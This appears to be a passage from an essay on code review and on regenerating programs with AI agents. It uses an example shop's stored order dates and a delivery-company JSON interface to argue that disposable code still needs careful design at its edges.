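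ezyang (2025) suggests how the two might fit together. A reviewer and an author may disagree about a check because only one of them knows what the rest of the system guarantees. They need to settle that once. After that, ezyang sees no reason for the author's changes to keep going through the same reviewer. On this view, reading is most useful when two people haven't worked together on that code before, and a team can do less of it as they come to agree.

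### When code is cheap to regenerate

The most radical way to avoid reviewing a program's design is to ignore it. Good design makes code easier to change, but if an agent can write a new version in an hour, a team could instead change the program's description and regenerate the code, without anyone having to understand the old version.

This is right for throwaway tools. Luu makes online versions of board games to play with friends, and each takes between a few seconds and a few hours of Luu's time. They don't need to be robust, as long as nobody hits a bug during a game. If one became hard to change, Luu could have AI write a new one, so even very messy code wouldn't matter.

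It also holds for isolated parts of larger systems. StrongDM's copies of Slack and Jira are a good example, because the real services define what the copies should do and no customer depends on them. The 24-line header function from the almost-good-code example is another, as long as no other program compares the values it produces. In both cases, a programmer can replace the whole part without requiring changes elsewhere.

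Stored data is the clearest exception. The shop can regenerate its whole program overnight, but it will still have thousands of orders with the delivery date saved as text. The new program has to read those orders, so it still has to handle dates in that format.

Public interfaces cause similar trouble. Suppose the delivery companies' computers fetch each order from the shop in this form:

```json
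{"order": 1042, "delivery": "12 March"}
```

The regenerated program sends this instead:

```json
{"order": 1042, "delivery_date": "2026-03-12"}
```

The new form is better designed, but every delivery company's software stops working until its own programmers update it, because the shop can't regenerate the companies' code.

Inside a company, other code may depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Patel and colleagues' experiment was in effect a small test of regeneration, and small differences in input checks and error handling were the clearest predictors of trouble with the next task. Regenerating a large program would produce many more such differences, and they would vary each time.

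Checking code can still take a lot of work even when generating it takes little. If the shop regenerates 10,000 lines, its programmers have to decide whether to trust 10,000 unfamiliar lines, even if they understood the previous version well. They could rely on tests, but those tests would need to cover everything that customers and other programs depend on. Horthy doubts that any amount of AI can quickly reproduce what software gains from 20 years of work.

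Regeneration therefore removes the need for taste inside the parts that a team can throw away, but makes it more important at their edges, because somebody has to decide which parts are disposable, which of their details other code may depend on, and in what format the program saves its data. The shop can regenerate its code for dealing with delivery companies every week if all of it sits behind one well-chosen interface, but not if it is spread over 14 files, because the shop can't safely throw any of those files away.
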